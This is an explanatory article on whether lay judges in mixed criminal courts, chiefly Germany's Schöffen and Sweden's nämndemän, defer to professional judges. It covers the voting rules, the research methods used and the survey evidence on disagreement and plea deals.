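# Deference of lay judges to professional judges in mixed courts

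## What is a mixed court, and can its lay members outvote the judge?

In a mixed court, also called a mixed tribunal, professional judges and citizens without legal training hear cases, deliberate and decide them together. The citizens are called lay judges or lay assessors, and in most systems their votes count as much as a professional's. One professional, the presiding judge, runs the hearing and leads the deliberation. A lay judge is called a Schöffe (plural Schöffen) in German criminal courts and a nämndeman (plural nämndemän) in Sweden.

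People have long asked whether the citizens on mixed courts decide anything or defer to the professional judge, meaning that they adopt the judge's view because it is the judge's. The answer depends partly on the law, which sets who sits on the court, how long they serve, and how many votes it takes to convict.

### The difference from a jury

In a jury trial, up to twelve jurors hear the evidence, a professional judge rules on law and procedure, and the jurors then decide without the judge whether the defendant is guilty. Machura (2016), in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, compares the American jury system with the ordinary German court of one judge and two Schöffen, which differs from it in almost every respect. Jurors decide questions of fact, while Schöffen decide questions of fact, law and procedure and help set the sentence if the court convicts. In the American trial, the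 lawyers present the evidence, and neither judge nor jury has read a case file. The German presiding judge has studied the file, introduces most of the evidence and questions witnesses first, while the Schöffen usually have no prior knowledge of the case.

Lay judges have a say in more matters than jurors do, but unlike jurors, they deliberate with a professional judge, who knows the case file and the law.

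Mixed courts are the usual form of lay participation in Europe. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans, 2023) counts 18 member states with mixed courts in criminal justice and five with juries (Austria and Sweden have both). Six have no lay judges or jurors in criminal cases. The 18 include some unusual hybrids. Danish jurors deliberate with the professional judges, but the two groups vote separately, and a conviction requires the votes of two-thirds of the jurors and a majority of the judges. In Belgium, three professional judges have deliberated on guilt with the twelve jurors since 2016, but they have no vote. Worldwide, close to two-thirds of countries let lay people decide at least some criminal cases, as jurors, lay judges or lay magistrates, according to *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024).

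The German model began as a political compromise between radical democrats, who wanted ordinary people in the courts, and a conservative state. Germany also had juries until 1924, and their name survives in the Schwurgericht ("jury court"), now the mixed chamber that tries murder and manslaughter.

### Who the lay judges are

Well over 100,000 Germans served as lay judges in 2016, about 60,000 of them in the criminal courts, where they are called Schöffen. *Das Schöffenamt*, the Brandenburg justice ministry's handbook for new Schöffen, describes how they are chosen. A municipal council proposes candidates, and an independent committee elects Schöffen from the list. They must be German citizens, should live in the municipality and should be at least 25 and under 70 when the term begins. Judges, prosecutors, practising lawyers and police officers should not serve. Everyone else must accept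 if elected, though doctors, nurses, people over 65 and some other groups may decline.

Accounts differ on how names reach the list. Hans and colleagues report that political parties put the candidates forward in practice. Machura cites figures from the eastern state of Saxony showing that parties and organisations hardly matter there and thousands of people apply on their own. The process may vary by region. Either way, German lay judges tend to be middle-class, well educated and in their fifties and sixties, rather than a cross-section of the public.

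A Schöffe serves for five years. The court assigns Schöffen to sitting days by lot and plans for no more than twelve days a year each, though long trials can increase the number. Machura puts the typical load at four to eight days, often with more than one case a day. A Schöffe near the end of a term has therefore taken part in many deliberations and may know the judges' habits, unlike a juror, who is called for a single case. Swedish political parties nominate the nämndemän, who serve four years. Croatian lay judges also serve fixed terms, but those in Japan and Taiwan sit for only one trial.

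### Why states have them

The usual justification for including lay judges is democratic. A court exercises state power over people, its rulings involve value judgements, and professional judges are a well-paid and highly educated group shaped by their institution. Lay judges come from other backgrounds and may bring different views.

Machura gives a more practical argument. When several people must agree on a decision, they have to give reasons, may raise alternatives, and are more likely to notice untested assumptions. No state can afford three professional judges for every serious case, and two citizens are a workable substitute. Their presence also makes the professional judge explain the law in words an outsider can follow.

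Some courts use lay judges for their knowledge or experience. German labour courts include representatives of employers and workers, and juvenile courts in Germany and Croatia require lay judges with experience in education or with young people.

Finally, lay judges may make verdicts more acceptable to the public, but the evidence is thin. Machura, who is sympathetic to the use of lay judges, says the size of the effect is unclear and points to one study. In it, young prisoners who thought better of the lay judges also thought their trial more just, but either opinion could have influenced the other.

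Legal scholars are among the opponents of lay judges in Germany, and the usual worry everywhere is that lay judges lack competence. According to Machura, one experienced German judge thought that Schöffen (lay judges) are no worse than professionals at working out what happened or choosing a punishment within the legal limits, and that professionals are better only at applying the letter of the law to the facts.

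Schöffen have an equal vote on questions of law, but the Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg expects them to rely on the professional judges when they cast it. The ministry urges them to judge the facts for themselves, but tells them that they will generally have to ask the professional judges what a statute contains and will also be guided by the professionals' opinion on how to interpret it. They may insist on a clear explanation.

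### The arithmetic in Germany

Section 263 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires a two-thirds majority for any decision against the defendant on guilt or its legal consequences (2024 text, in English on the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence* page). "Guilt" here includes circumstances that exclude, reduce or increase criminal liability. If the votes fall short, the court must acquit, according to *Das Schöffenamt* (2023), which the Berliner Senatsverwaltung für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz wrote for the city's new Schöffen.

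What two-thirds means depends on the size of the panel, and there are three sizes:

- In the local court (Amtsgericht), one judge and two Schöffen try cases in which the likely sentence is between two and four years. A single judge handles anything lighter.
- In the regional court (Landgericht), which takes the graver cases, the full chamber has three professional judges and two Schöffen.
- In simpler cases the regional court can sit with two professionals and two Schöffen, though never in a murder trial, as Universität Würzburg (2026) notes in its outline of the current rules. The local court occasionally adds a second judge as well, which produces the same panel of four.

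A two-thirds majority takes two votes on a panel of three, three on a panel of four (two-thirds is 2.67), and four on a panel of five (two-thirds is 3.33). On each of these panels, all members but one must agree.

Any two members can therefore prevent a conviction. Every German criminal panel with Schöffen has exactly two of them, so they can do so by voting together, even against three professional judges. A single Schöffe cannot, because the remaining members always have just enough votes to convict.

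Convicting is harder. In the court of three, the two Schöffen make up the required majority and can convict a defendant whom the judge would acquit. In the court of four they need one professional judge to join them, and in the court of five they need two.

| Panel | Votes needed to convict | Can the lay judges convict against all the professionals? | Can they acquit against all the professionals? |
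|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 judge and 2 Schöffen | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, 2 judges and 2 Schöffen | 3 of 4 | No | Yes |
| Germany, 3 judges and 2 Schöffen | 4 of 5 | No | Yes |
| Sweden, 1 judge and 3 nämndemän | 3 of 4 | Yes, if all three agree | Yes, any two are enough |

Sentencing needs its own voting procedure because the members may each propose a different sentence. The court starts with the harshest proposal and adds its votes to those for the next harshest, continuing down until it reaches the required majority. The Brandenburg handbook gives the example of a five-member chamber in which two members want a year in prison, two want eight months and one wants six months. The two votes for a year are added to the two for eight months, so the sentence is eight months. If there are only two proposals and neither has enough votes, the court imposes the milder one. For example,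 if three members vote for six months and two for four months, the sentence is four months.

Because the required majority is always all members but one, both rules produce the same sentence, which is the second vote when the members' individual votes are ordered from mildest to harshest. In the last example the votes are four, four, six, six and six months, so the sentence is four months. Two Schöffen who want leniency can therefore be sure of a sentence no harsher than the one they both support, but two who want severity can outvote the professionals only in the court of three.

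The two-thirds rule does not apply to every decision. An absolute majority can decide, for instance, whether the limitation period for the offence has run out, because that is not part of the question of guilt. On such points three professionals can outvote two Schöffen, and in a local court of two judges and two Schöffen the presiding judge's vote breaks a tie. German administrative courts, which hear citizens' complaints against public authorities, often sit with three professionals and two lay judges and decide everything by simple majority, so the lay judges cannot carry or block a decision unless a professional votes with them.

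The law also fixes the order of voting. Schöffen vote before the professional judges, with younger Schöffen voting before older ones, and the presiding judge votes last. The exception is a professional judge who has prepared the case as reporting judge, who votes first. This order lets lay judges commit themselves before the presiding judge does, but they can still hear the presiding judge's opinion in the discussion before the vote.

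Even when the Schöffen win the vote, the professional judges write the judgment, and the Schöffen neither help write it nor sign it. A presiding judge may therefore have to write the reasons for a verdict he or she opposed. Machura collects reports of judges who signalled their dissent in court by announcing that "nevertheless" the panel had reached its decision, or who put obvious errors into the written reasons so that a higher court would overturn the result. He gives no figures, and such conduct may well be rare.

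### Sweden and Croatia

A Swedish district court normally tries a criminal case with one professional judge and three lay judges (nämndemän), each of whom has a vote. The majority decides, and in a tie the milder outcome for the defendant prevails, so a conviction takes three votes. The judge needs the vote of one lay judge to acquit and two to convict. The three lay judges can convict against the judge's vote. They formally have more power than lay judges on any of the German panels, because two of them can force an acquittal even if the third votes with the judge to convict.

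In the 1990s, when the main research there was done, Croatia used panels of one professional and two lay judges, or two professionals and three lay judges for the gravest charges. Both panels decided by simple majority, so the lay judges could convict or acquit without the professionals' votes. Croatia adopted a new code of criminal procedure in 2008, so these figures may not describe today's courts.

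### Votes that lay judges seldom use

Lay judges in all three countries have thus been able to outvote the presiding judge in at least some of their courts, and in Germany they can block a conviction in every criminal court that includes them. They seldom do either. Machura reports that German panels rarely take a formal vote. They talk until everyone seems to agree, and the presiding judge is only very occasionally in the minority.

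In 2004, the Argentine province of Córdoba introduced a mixed court with a far larger lay majority. Eight citizens sit with three professional judges, and the presiding judge votes only if the other ten are evenly split. In Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues' *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*, María Inés Bergoglio examines the final votes on 721 defendants tried in these courts between 2005 and 2017. Lay members and judges disagreed more often there than in other countries' mixed courts. Still, the citizens almost never outvoted both voting judges, although six of the eight were enough to do so.

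## How can deference be told apart from agreement?

Lay judges who almost never outvote the professionals may be deferring to them, or may simply see most cases the same way. In Córdoba, more than three-quarters of verdicts are unanimous, which fits both explanations. Hans and colleagues consider it unclear whether the professionals achieve this unanimity through appropriate or undue influence.

Lay people and judges often agree even when they decide separately. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, examined more than 300 American trials for serious crimes. Before the jury returned its verdict, the judge wrote down the verdict he or she would have given. The two matched in over 70% of the trials, about the same rate as in a well-known study of trials in the 1950s. When they differed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would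 have convicted. The jurors deliberated without the judge, so deference can hardly explain this much agreement.

One would expect even more agreement in a German mixed court without deference, because some of its defendants plead guilty, as Machura points out, while in the United States plea bargains keep such cases away from juries. The 70% is also a rough guide because the American judges were giving hypothetical verdicts and the researchers had deliberately looked for courts with enough hung juries (juries that fail to agree) to study.

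### Four steps from disagreement to outvoting

Lay judges outvote the presiding judge only if they see the case differently at first, say so in the deliberation, hold to their view until the decision, and have enough votes to win. A count of outvotings therefore includes only cases that meet all four conditions.

An invented example shows how much such a count can hide. Two courts each hear 1,000 cases:

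| Invented example | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges first see the case differently | 100 | 10 |
| They say so | 50 | 10 |
| They hold to their view until the vote | 20 | 10 |
| They outvote the presiding judge | 10 | 10 |

In both courts, lay judges outvote the presiding judge in 1% of cases. In Court A, they initially disagree with the presiding judge in 100 cases, but they keep quiet in 50, drop their objection in 30, lose the vote in 10 and win it in 10. In Court B, they win every time they disagree.

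Counting lay dissents, meaning votes against the court's majority, would be even more misleading. Lay judges give way more often in Court A, yet Court A has 10 dissents and Court B has none, because Court B's lay judges are always on the winning side.

A lay judge's objection can disappear before the vote because the presiding judge accepts it, or because the panel settles on a sentence between those proposed by the lay and professional judges. The lay judges would then have changed the result without outvoting anyone. A low rate of outvoting can therefore result from lay influence as well as deference.

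### Different reasons for giving way

Even a complete record of the four steps would not show why lay judges gave way. Suppose a man took a neighbour's bicycle without asking and returned it the next day. A lay judge wants to convict him of theft, but the presiding judge thinks this was not theft, and the lay judge goes along with an acquittal on that charge. The lay judge could have had any of several reasons for doing so.

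The presiding judge may have explained that theft requires an intention to keep the thing, and that returning the bicycle suggests the man had none. If the lay judge accepts this explanation, the deference is informed, because the lay judge has to trust the presiding judge about what the law says but can follow the reasoning and check it against the evidence. If the presiding judge said only "that isn't theft", and the lay judge accepted it because a judge had said it, the lay judge deferred to rank and would have gone along just as readily if the presiding judge had been wrong. Or the lay judge may still think the man is a thief but say nothing to avoid an argument. This is not strictly deference, because the lay judge has not adopted the presiding judge's view, but the court reaches the same decision.

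Informed deference and deference to rank are hard to separate when only the professional judge can check the reason given. Machura cites an Austrian study in which professional judges persuaded dissenting lay judges by citing the courts' usual practice, which only the professionals knew. A German Schöffe who answered one of Machura's surveys said that lay judges often ask how courts have decided comparable cases, and that the presiding judge can steer the decision with the answer. Treating like cases alike is a good reason to change one's mind about a sentence, but a lay judge who has never seen the comparable cases cannot tell whether the presiding judge has described them fairly.

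### What each research method can see

German deliberations are confidential, which makes disagreement difficult to measure reliably (Rennig, 2001, *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*). Researchers can watch the public hearing, but lay judges' behaviour there is a poor guide to whether they defer, because they are most active in the deliberation (Machura and Rennig, 2021, *In the Name of the People*). Observers regularly remark on how little the lay judges, or Schöffen, do at the hearing. According to *Interaction Between Lay Assessors and Professional Judges in German Mixed Courts* (Machura, 2001), an important reason is that they know too little about the case to ask questions. Junior professional judges do not ask many either.

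One method is to send questionnaires to presiding judges, as Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel did in a German survey published in 1972. The presiding judge hears every objection that a lay judge raises and knows how the case ended. But the judge cannot report a disagreement that nobody voiced, and may take silence for consent. Judges may also forget small concessions they made during the discussion. Both errors make lay judges look more compliant, or more contented, than they were.

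**Questionnaires to lay judges.** Lay judges know when they disagreed and kept quiet, so researchers can also ask them about disagreement they never voiced. Their answers probably overstate their influence, since people like to think their service mattered. *Geschworenen- und Schöffengericht* (Machura 2009) reports a survey of 568 Schöffen in Bochum and Frankfurt, conducted in 1996 and 1997. More than 70% in each city thought the court would have decided at least some cases differently without lay judges. They could not know what the presiding judge would have done alone, and some may have been thinking of other lay judges' influence rather than their own.

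Pivaty, Hübner and colleagues (2025) compared Belgium, Sweden, and England and Wales in *Lay justice in Western Europe*, and also found that lay people believe they have more input than professional judges acknowledge. Asking both groups about the same cases would give a better idea of how much input lay people actually have than asking either group alone.

An interviewer can ask why a lay judge gave way, which a questionnaire can do only crudely. Machura interviewed 51 of the Bochum Schöffen for half an hour to two hours each. But interview samples are usually small, and people are not always good at explaining their own behaviour. Someone who followed the presiding judge out of respect for rank may sincerely remember being convinced by the argument.

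Swedish judgments record the dissenting opinions of lay judges, so researchers can count them across many cases without relying on anyone's memory. But these records show only the lay judges who held out and lost, not those who gave way earlier. Some may switch a losing vote at the last moment to make the decision unanimous, which researchers call dissent aversion. Dissent rates therefore probably understate disagreement.

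If a court assigns lay judges to cases at random, panels with different lay judges should receive a similar mix of defendants over many trials, so researchers can compare their verdicts. If panels that include members of a certain political party convict more often, for example, those members have influenced the outcome, even if nobody ever dissented. A study at the district court in Gothenburg, Sweden, used this approach. The method detects only influence that differs from one lay judge to another. If all lay judges pushed verdicts in the same direction, the panels would not differ and their influence would go undetected. The comparison also cannot show whether lay judges got their way by argument or by votes.

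**Laboratory cases.** In an experiment, researchers can record each person's opinion before the discussion starts and control what the judge says. They could have the judge give some groups a sound reason, others a bare opinion and the rest a mistaken opinion, which would separate informed deference from deference to rank. However, the verdicts have no real consequences. Participants also meet the judge as a stranger, whereas Schöffen in court may have sat with the same judge several times and expect to do so again. Some experimenters have recruited real lay judges, as in the decision-making experiments with 67 Schöffen that Machura mentions.

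Eisenberg and colleagues came closer to following real cases through the steps. They asked judges for their own verdicts in advance and asked jurors about the first and final votes in the jury room. A similar study of mixed courts would ask every member for a private opinion before deliberation and compare it with the result. It would still need interviews to find out why people changed their minds, and the secrecy of deliberation would make it difficult to carry out in Germany.

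### Do German courts have much to disagree about?

Machura objects that American scholars often judge European mixed courts by how frequently lay judges outvote professionals. He thinks this measure doesn't account for how German courts work.

One reason lay and professional judges may agree without deference is that few doubtful cases come to trial. The police and prosecutors select cases that are likely to end in conviction, and a judge then reads the file and decides whether the case should go ahead. In other kinds of court, lawyers often discourage clients from pursuing weak claims. When the panel begins to deliberate, its members usually have a similar impression of the case.

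The other is the preference for consensus, which makes formal votes rare. One court president told Machura that he had never experienced one in almost four decades of work. Since nobody has to take a firm position, opinions can shift gradually, and many participants leave thinking the decision is roughly what they had in mind from the start. Asking them afterwards how often they disagreed, or how often someone was outvoted, may therefore miss much of what happened.

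The argument about filtering is partly persuasive. In terms of the four steps, it explains why few disagreements would arise in the first place, and so why Germany might resemble Court B more than Court A. It applies better to guilt than to punishment, though. Prosecutors choose cases in which they expect a conviction, but two people who are equally sure that a defendant is guilty can still disagree about whether he should go to prison for one year or two.

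In 2000, Machura surveyed 301 lay judges in administrative courts in Hesse and Saxony-Anhalt, asking separately about voicing a different opinion and getting it accepted. During their most recent service, 74% said they had at least sometimes put forward a different view from a professional judge's, but only 38% said they had at least sometimes prevailed. For the presiding judge in particular, the figures were 60% and 31%. Almost half said they had hardly ever or never prevailed against a professional.

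These figures come from answers such as "sometimes" and "hardly ever", not from counts of cases, so they do not show what share of the disagreements lay judges won. Some of the disagreements may also have been minor. Still, many lay judges did disagree, and they spoke up more often than they succeeded.

The voting rules may explain part of the gap. In administrative courts, the professionals often outnumber the lay judges and can outvote them even when the lay judges hold to their view. The Schöffen in Bochum and Frankfurt, who outnumber the professional judge in the usual panel of three, more often reported getting their way. But administrative cases may also be harder for lay people to argue about than criminal cases, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

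Filtering might also contribute indirectly. If most cases that come to court are clear, a lay judge who disagrees with everyone else is more likely to be mistaken, and may give way for good reason. In the administrative survey, lay judges whose expectations differed more from the court's decisions did report less success. But lay judges also reported more success if they had read the file, if the presiding judge gave them enough opportunity to speak, and if they felt accepted by the professionals. These factors have little to do with how clear the case was, though feeling accepted could be a result of success rather than a cause. Formal education and years of service made no significant difference.

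A preference for consensus also does not explain whose opinion changes, since a panel could reach agreement by moving towards the lay judges as easily as towards the professional. In the German court of three, according to Rennig, a professional judge in the minority has a good chance of winning over one of the two Schöffen, while a Schöffe in the minority is more likely to be persuaded than to persuade. If the Schöffen do not agree with each other from the start, their chance of prevailing is close to zero. Rennig relies on anecdotal evidence, and a presiding judge may persuade through better reasons as well as higher rank. But the two lay judges can outvote the professional, so when they disagree with the judge and still lose, at least one of them has given way.

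## How often do German lay judges differ from the professional judge?

There is no official count of how often German lay judges (Schöffen) disagree with professional judges. Deliberations are secret, and disclosing them is a crime, as Thomas Rönnau notes in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System*. Researchers have therefore had to ask judges and Schöffen about their experience, and the answers seem to conflict. In one small study, Schöffen would have decided differently from the professional judges in 4 to 5% of cases. In a larger survey, more than 70% of respondents thought that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay judges.

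### What presiding judges reported

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges whether they would have decided criminal cases differently from the jury. Casper and Zeisel adapted this idea for *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), asking presiding judges, case by case, about disagreements with the lay members of their panels.

The German judges had a harder question to answer because they had taken part in the deliberation and might not remember exactly what they thought at the start.

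According to Machura, Casper and Zeisel found that panel members usually started with much the same impression of the case, particularly after a guilty plea, and that lay judges had the most influence where they clearly outnumbered the professionals.

*Mixed Court and Jury Court* (Langbein 1981) mentions that Casper and Zeisel found more disagreement in a small amount of data from the old Schwurgericht, which tried serious crimes with three professional judges and six lay members. Under today's two-thirds rule, the six lay members of that panel could have convicted without a single professional vote, and any four of them could have prevented a conviction. The kind of case may also have contributed to the disagreement. Since a reform in the mid-1970s, the Schwurgericht has had only two lay members, so these results reveal little about how murder trials work today.

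Casper concluded from the results that "German lay judges exercise independent judgment in criminal cases" and serve a purpose similar to that of American juries, because they bring the community's values and experience into the court. Machura agrees, quoting this conclusion from a 1980 article about the American court in West Berlin.

Casper's conclusion is better supported for the cases in which lay judges disagreed than for the many more in which none did, because a presiding judge cannot easily tell whether a lay judge agrees or is deferring.

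### Why one objector is not enough

Some private disagreement with the judge does not affect the result because the two Schöffen do not share it. Rennig observed that they have almost no chance of prevailing unless they start from a common position, which follows largely from the voting rules. In the court of one judge and two Schöffen, if one Schöffe wants to convict and the other wants to acquit, the judge's vote decides the verdict. The judge's view can also prevail on the sentence when one Schöffe wants a milder punishment than the judge and the other a harsher one.

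If each of the two Schöffen disagreed with the judge about guilt in 5 cases out of 100, and their disagreements were unrelated, both would disagree with the judge in only 1 case out of 400. If they always disagreed in the same cases, the figure would be 5 out of 100. The true figure is probably in between, since a case that troubles one lay judge is more likely to trouble the other. The lay judges could therefore outvote the judge in at most the share of cases in which a particular lay judge disagrees, and perhaps in far fewer.

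In a 1993 book on how Schöffen and professional judges reach decisions, Rennig asked whether courts would have decided cases differently without lay judges. He concluded from the answers that respondents saw the Schöffen's general influence on judgments as relatively low. He also reported that Schöffen rarely put forward extreme opinions.

One explanation for the low rate of disagreement is that lay judges resemble professional judges. Machura, citing Rennig and an earlier study of youth courts, suggests that middle-class, well-educated lay judges in their fifties and sixties often hold views similar to a typical professional judge's. This would make disagreement rare even without deference. It would also weaken one argument for having lay judges, that they bring a different outlook.

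### What the Schöffen reported

Machura put Rennig's question to Schöffen at the local courts in Bochum (151) and Frankfurt (417), including lay judges from the youth courts. The figure of more than 70% comes from these surveys. Rennig had concluded from answers to the same question that lay influence was fairly low.

The two courts were quite different. Bochum is a former coal and steel town where the ideals of the labour movement were still strong. Its court was friendly to lay judges, who tended to see offenders as people who had gone astray and needed reform. In Frankfurt, a financial centre with a major international airport, lay judges were more punitive and tended to see offenders as outsiders. The professional judges there were more concerned with getting through cases quickly. The answer was above 70% in both places, so it probably does not depend on an unusually welcoming court.

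About 80% of the lay judges also rated their cooperation with the professional judges on their most recent day in court as good or very good. The rating depended mainly on how fairly they thought the presiding judge had treated them. A lay judge can find a judge fair and pleasant without having affected the result, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much influence lay judges have.

Andreas Glöckner and Miriam Landsberg's study of 67 Schöffen, published in 2010 and 2011, comes closest to giving a per-case rate of disagreement. It consisted mainly of decision-making experiments, but the Schöffen also described their time in court. They reported that in 4 to 5% of cases they would have preferred a different decision from the one the professional judges favored. Most said they contributed to the deliberation and had offered dissenting opinions, and they felt the presiding judge treated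 them well.

The 4 to 5% describes how often the Schöffen would have preferred a different result, not how often they changed one. In some of those cases they may have kept quiet or lost. The figure may also leave out cases in which they first disagreed but then changed their minds or persuaded the judge, because no difference remained to report. And 67 people recalling past cases cannot give a precise national figure.

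### Why 70% and 5% can both be right

Machura's figure is a share of people, each looking back over all their cases, while Glöckner and Landsberg's is a share of cases. Even if disagreement occurs in only a few cases out of a hundred, most people who sit often enough will eventually experience it.

The table shows how quickly this adds up, assuming for simplicity that cases are independent and that each has the same chance of ending differently because of the lay judges.

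| Chance that lay judges change the result of a case | Schöffen who have seen it at least once after 10 cases | After 30 cases | After 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 55% |
| 4% | 34% | 71% | 96% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |

A Schöffe who sits eight days a year and hears two cases a day would hear about 80 cases in a full five-year term. If lay judges had a 4% chance of changing the result in each case, about 71% of Schöffen would have seen this happen at least once within 30 cases, which is close to what Machura found.

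But this does not fully explain the answers. The Frankfurt court's Schöffen were early in their term when Machura surveyed them, and 54% were in their first year of service. A lay judge who had heard only ten cases would need about an 11% chance of changing the result in each one to have a 70% chance of changing at least one. So either lay judges change the result in more than 4 to 5% of cases, or some respondents were counting small changes or expressing a general belief that lay judges matter. At least some were probably expressing that belief, since they could not know what the judge would have decided alone.

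Presiding judges, by contrast, can undercount the cases in which lay judges made a difference. Suppose a presiding judge enters the deliberation with a prison sentence of about 18 months in mind. A lay judge points out that the defendant has just found steady work, and the presiding judge proposes 15 months, which everyone accepts. The lay judge may remember having reduced the sentence, while the presiding judge may just as honestly remember weighing all the circumstances and arriving at 15 months without disagreement, and so would not report a case of lay influence.

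Misunderstandings of this kind are more likely over sentences than over guilt, because a sentence can change by a few months without anyone changing sides, while a move from conviction to acquittal clearly changes the result. A study that counts only clear reversals will therefore miss much of lay judges' influence on punishment, and answers to a question about "some cases" will include even trivial adjustments.

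### Deals that bypass the Schöffen

Most of these figures describe disagreement in the deliberation. But in some cases, the professionals have largely settled the outcome before the deliberation begins.

German judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers have long made deals in criminal cases, although Langbein called Germany a "Land Without Plea Bargaining" in the title of a 1979 article and in 1981 recommended the mixed court to Americans as a better way of handling serious cases than plea bargaining. Parliament regulated the deals in 2009, and Iberl and Kinzig (2023) set out the rules in *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess*. The court may offer an upper and a lower limit for the sentence, usually in return for a confession, and the defendant and the prosecution must agree. The parties may not bargain over the guilty verdict or fix an exact sentence. Since the Schöffen are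 members of the court, they must be present and vote on the deal.

Before 2020, the evidence on whether Schöffen (lay judges) are involved in deals came mainly from small studies of professionals, which Iberl and Kinzig review. In 2005, Karsten Altenhain and two colleagues questioned 142 lawyers in North Rhine-Westphalia who worked mainly on business crime. Only about a fifth said Schöffen typically took part in talks outside the hearing. Some said the Schöffen were not at court before the hearing, and others said they lacked the competence. In a 2007 study by Heinz Schöch, 28 of 39 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers said Schöffen were regularly brought into deals, but one said the Schöffen only had to nod the deals through afterwards.

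A government-commissioned study published in 2020 included interviews with judges about who took part in such talks. Only 12 of 128 local court judges mentioned the Schöffen, and half of those said they always involved them while half said they never did. At the regional courts, 87 of 129 judges mentioned them, with a similar split. Whether the Schöffen are involved seems to depend heavily on the judge.

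Iberl and Kinzig then surveyed the Schöffen online. All 16 state justice administrations and the lay judges' association helped them collect almost 9,000 questionnaires, far more than any earlier German survey of lay judges. Respondents estimated how many criminal trials they had taken part in since 2014, how many of those involved deals, and in how many of the deals the court had actively included them or had left them out even though they were present.

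The University of Tübingen's press release on the survey results, *Schöffen-Studie* (2023), reports that courts often break the law by leaving Schöffen (lay judges) out of deals, and that Schöffen also often take part in deals that are illegal. The researchers' institute concludes in its *Nationwide Survey of Lay Judges* that lay judges rarely have as much influence on the outcome as their equal vote should give them, and that they often appear to be "extras". Most respondents nevertheless considered the office important and would serve again.

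The survey was voluntary, and Iberl and Kinzig acknowledge that some people may have taken part because they had a grievance. This could have made complaints more common in the responses. But the earlier interviews with professionals also suggest that many judges negotiate without the Schöffen, and professionals have little reason to exaggerate that.

In a small online survey for a master's thesis in 2020, Schecker asked 52 Schöffen whether they would like to take part in decisions outside the main hearing. They were about evenly split. Some also said that serving had not increased their trust in the courts, partly because there were too many deals.

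Deals make a low rate of disagreement harder to interpret. Schöffen who hear about a deal only after the professionals have agreed on it can still refuse, but they may know too little about the case to judge whether the sentence is reasonable. They also know that refusing could undo an arrangement everyone else has accepted. If they say yes, researchers will record no disagreement, even though the Schöffen neither reached the same view independently nor weighed the judge's reasons against their own.

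Schöffen can use their vote effectively if they insist. One judge told a researcher about a Schöffe who refused to approve a deal until he could read the case file. Other professionals interviewed for the same study of business crime stressed that any agreement was provisional until the Schöffen consented. But some of the Schöffen in Machura's earlier survey complained that judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers discussed cases during breaks without them, and a few had the impression that everything was settled before the hearing. In accounts of both deals and deliberations, lay judges report little opportunity to use the right to object that professionals describe.

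### Decoration or independent judgement?

In Rönnau's summary, German opponents of lay judges argue on empirical grounds that Schöffen seldom ask searching questions or form a view that differs from the professionals', so they have little influence and do not improve judgments. Rönnau also quotes opponents who call lay judges a "democratic fig leaf" and dismiss the arguments for them as "putting lipstick on a pig".

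Both sides rely on much the same research. Rönnau cites Casper and Zeisel, Rennig, and Machura in presenting the opponents' case. Iberl and Kinzig cite Casper and Zeisel and Rennig for the view that lay judges have limited influence even without a deal. Machura draws on the same studies and concludes that Casper was right about independent judgement. Both sides agree that lay judges rarely change the result, but they disagree about how often lay judges would have to do so to be worth having.

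The German rate of disagreement looks very low compared with that of American juries. Judges and juries in the United States disagreed on the verdict in almost 30% of the trials that Eisenberg's team examined, while the Schöffen in Glöckner and Landsberg's study would have preferred a different outcome in only 4 to 5% of cases. Part of the gap arises because American juries do not hear cases in which the defendant pleads guilty, and part because many of the Schöffen had heard the judge's arguments before they settled on a view. These differences probably do not explain the whole gap.

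By Rönnau's figures, Schöffen took part in 137,615 of the criminal proceedings that German courts completed in 2014, about a fifth of the total. If the 4 to 5% held nationwide, a given lay judge on the panel would have preferred a different result in roughly 5,500 to 6,900 of them. It is unknown how many defendants received a different verdict or sentence because of such disagreements, but lay judges would not have to prevail often to affect hundreds of people a year.

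A low rate of disagreement should reassure people who worry that untrained judges will convict the innocent or ignore the law, but it will disappoint those who want lay judges to correct the professionals. Rönnau describes Glöckner's research team as rather sceptical that lay judges improve judgments, but also writes, paraphrasing the team's report, that they have little potential to cause a problem.

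Machura defends Casper by arguing that Schöffen speak up when a proposed decision seems unjust or the court has treated someone unfairly. If so, they could be an effective safeguard even if they rarely disagree with the professional judge. Lay judges in administrative courts did voice a different opinion more often when they thought a hearing was unfair or expected an unjust outcome, but Machura did not find the same effect among the Schöffen in Bochum and Frankfurt. His argument is therefore plausible for the criminal courts, but his survey did not establish it.

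Rönnau also wants to keep lay judges, for reasons that apply even if they never disagree with the professional judge. One is the familiar point that explaining a case in plain words can expose weak reasoning. Rönnau is also convinced that judges behave more carefully when citizens are in the room. Both effects could occur in a case where everyone agrees from the start, so they would not show up in a count of disagreements. But Rönnau offers no measurements of either effect, and it would be hard to find out how the same judges would have reasoned without lay judges.

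These benefits also depend on the Schöffen being present while the professionals are still deciding. In a 2018 essay, Rönnau himself described the Schöffe as a "puppet" in proceedings that end in a deal. He argued that the talks mostly take place without the lay judges, who then rely on the professionals' filtered reports. A judge who has already reached an agreement with the lawyers may still explain it to the Schöffen in plain words, but has much less reason to reconsider it if they are not convinced.

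## What do records and surveys in Sweden and its neighbours show?

Swedish judgments are public and record dissents by both lay judges (nämndemän) and professional judges, whereas German researchers have to ask judges and lay judges how often they disagree. Deliberations are secret in both countries.

Dissents are rare, but this does not necessarily mean that nämndemän follow the judge. A study in Gothenburg found that the chance of conviction depended partly on which nämndemän happened to be sitting, even though almost all the verdicts were unanimous.

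### A vote for each lay judge

Until 1983, Swedish lay judges (nämndemän) could outvote the professional judge only as a group. Since then, each has had a separate vote.

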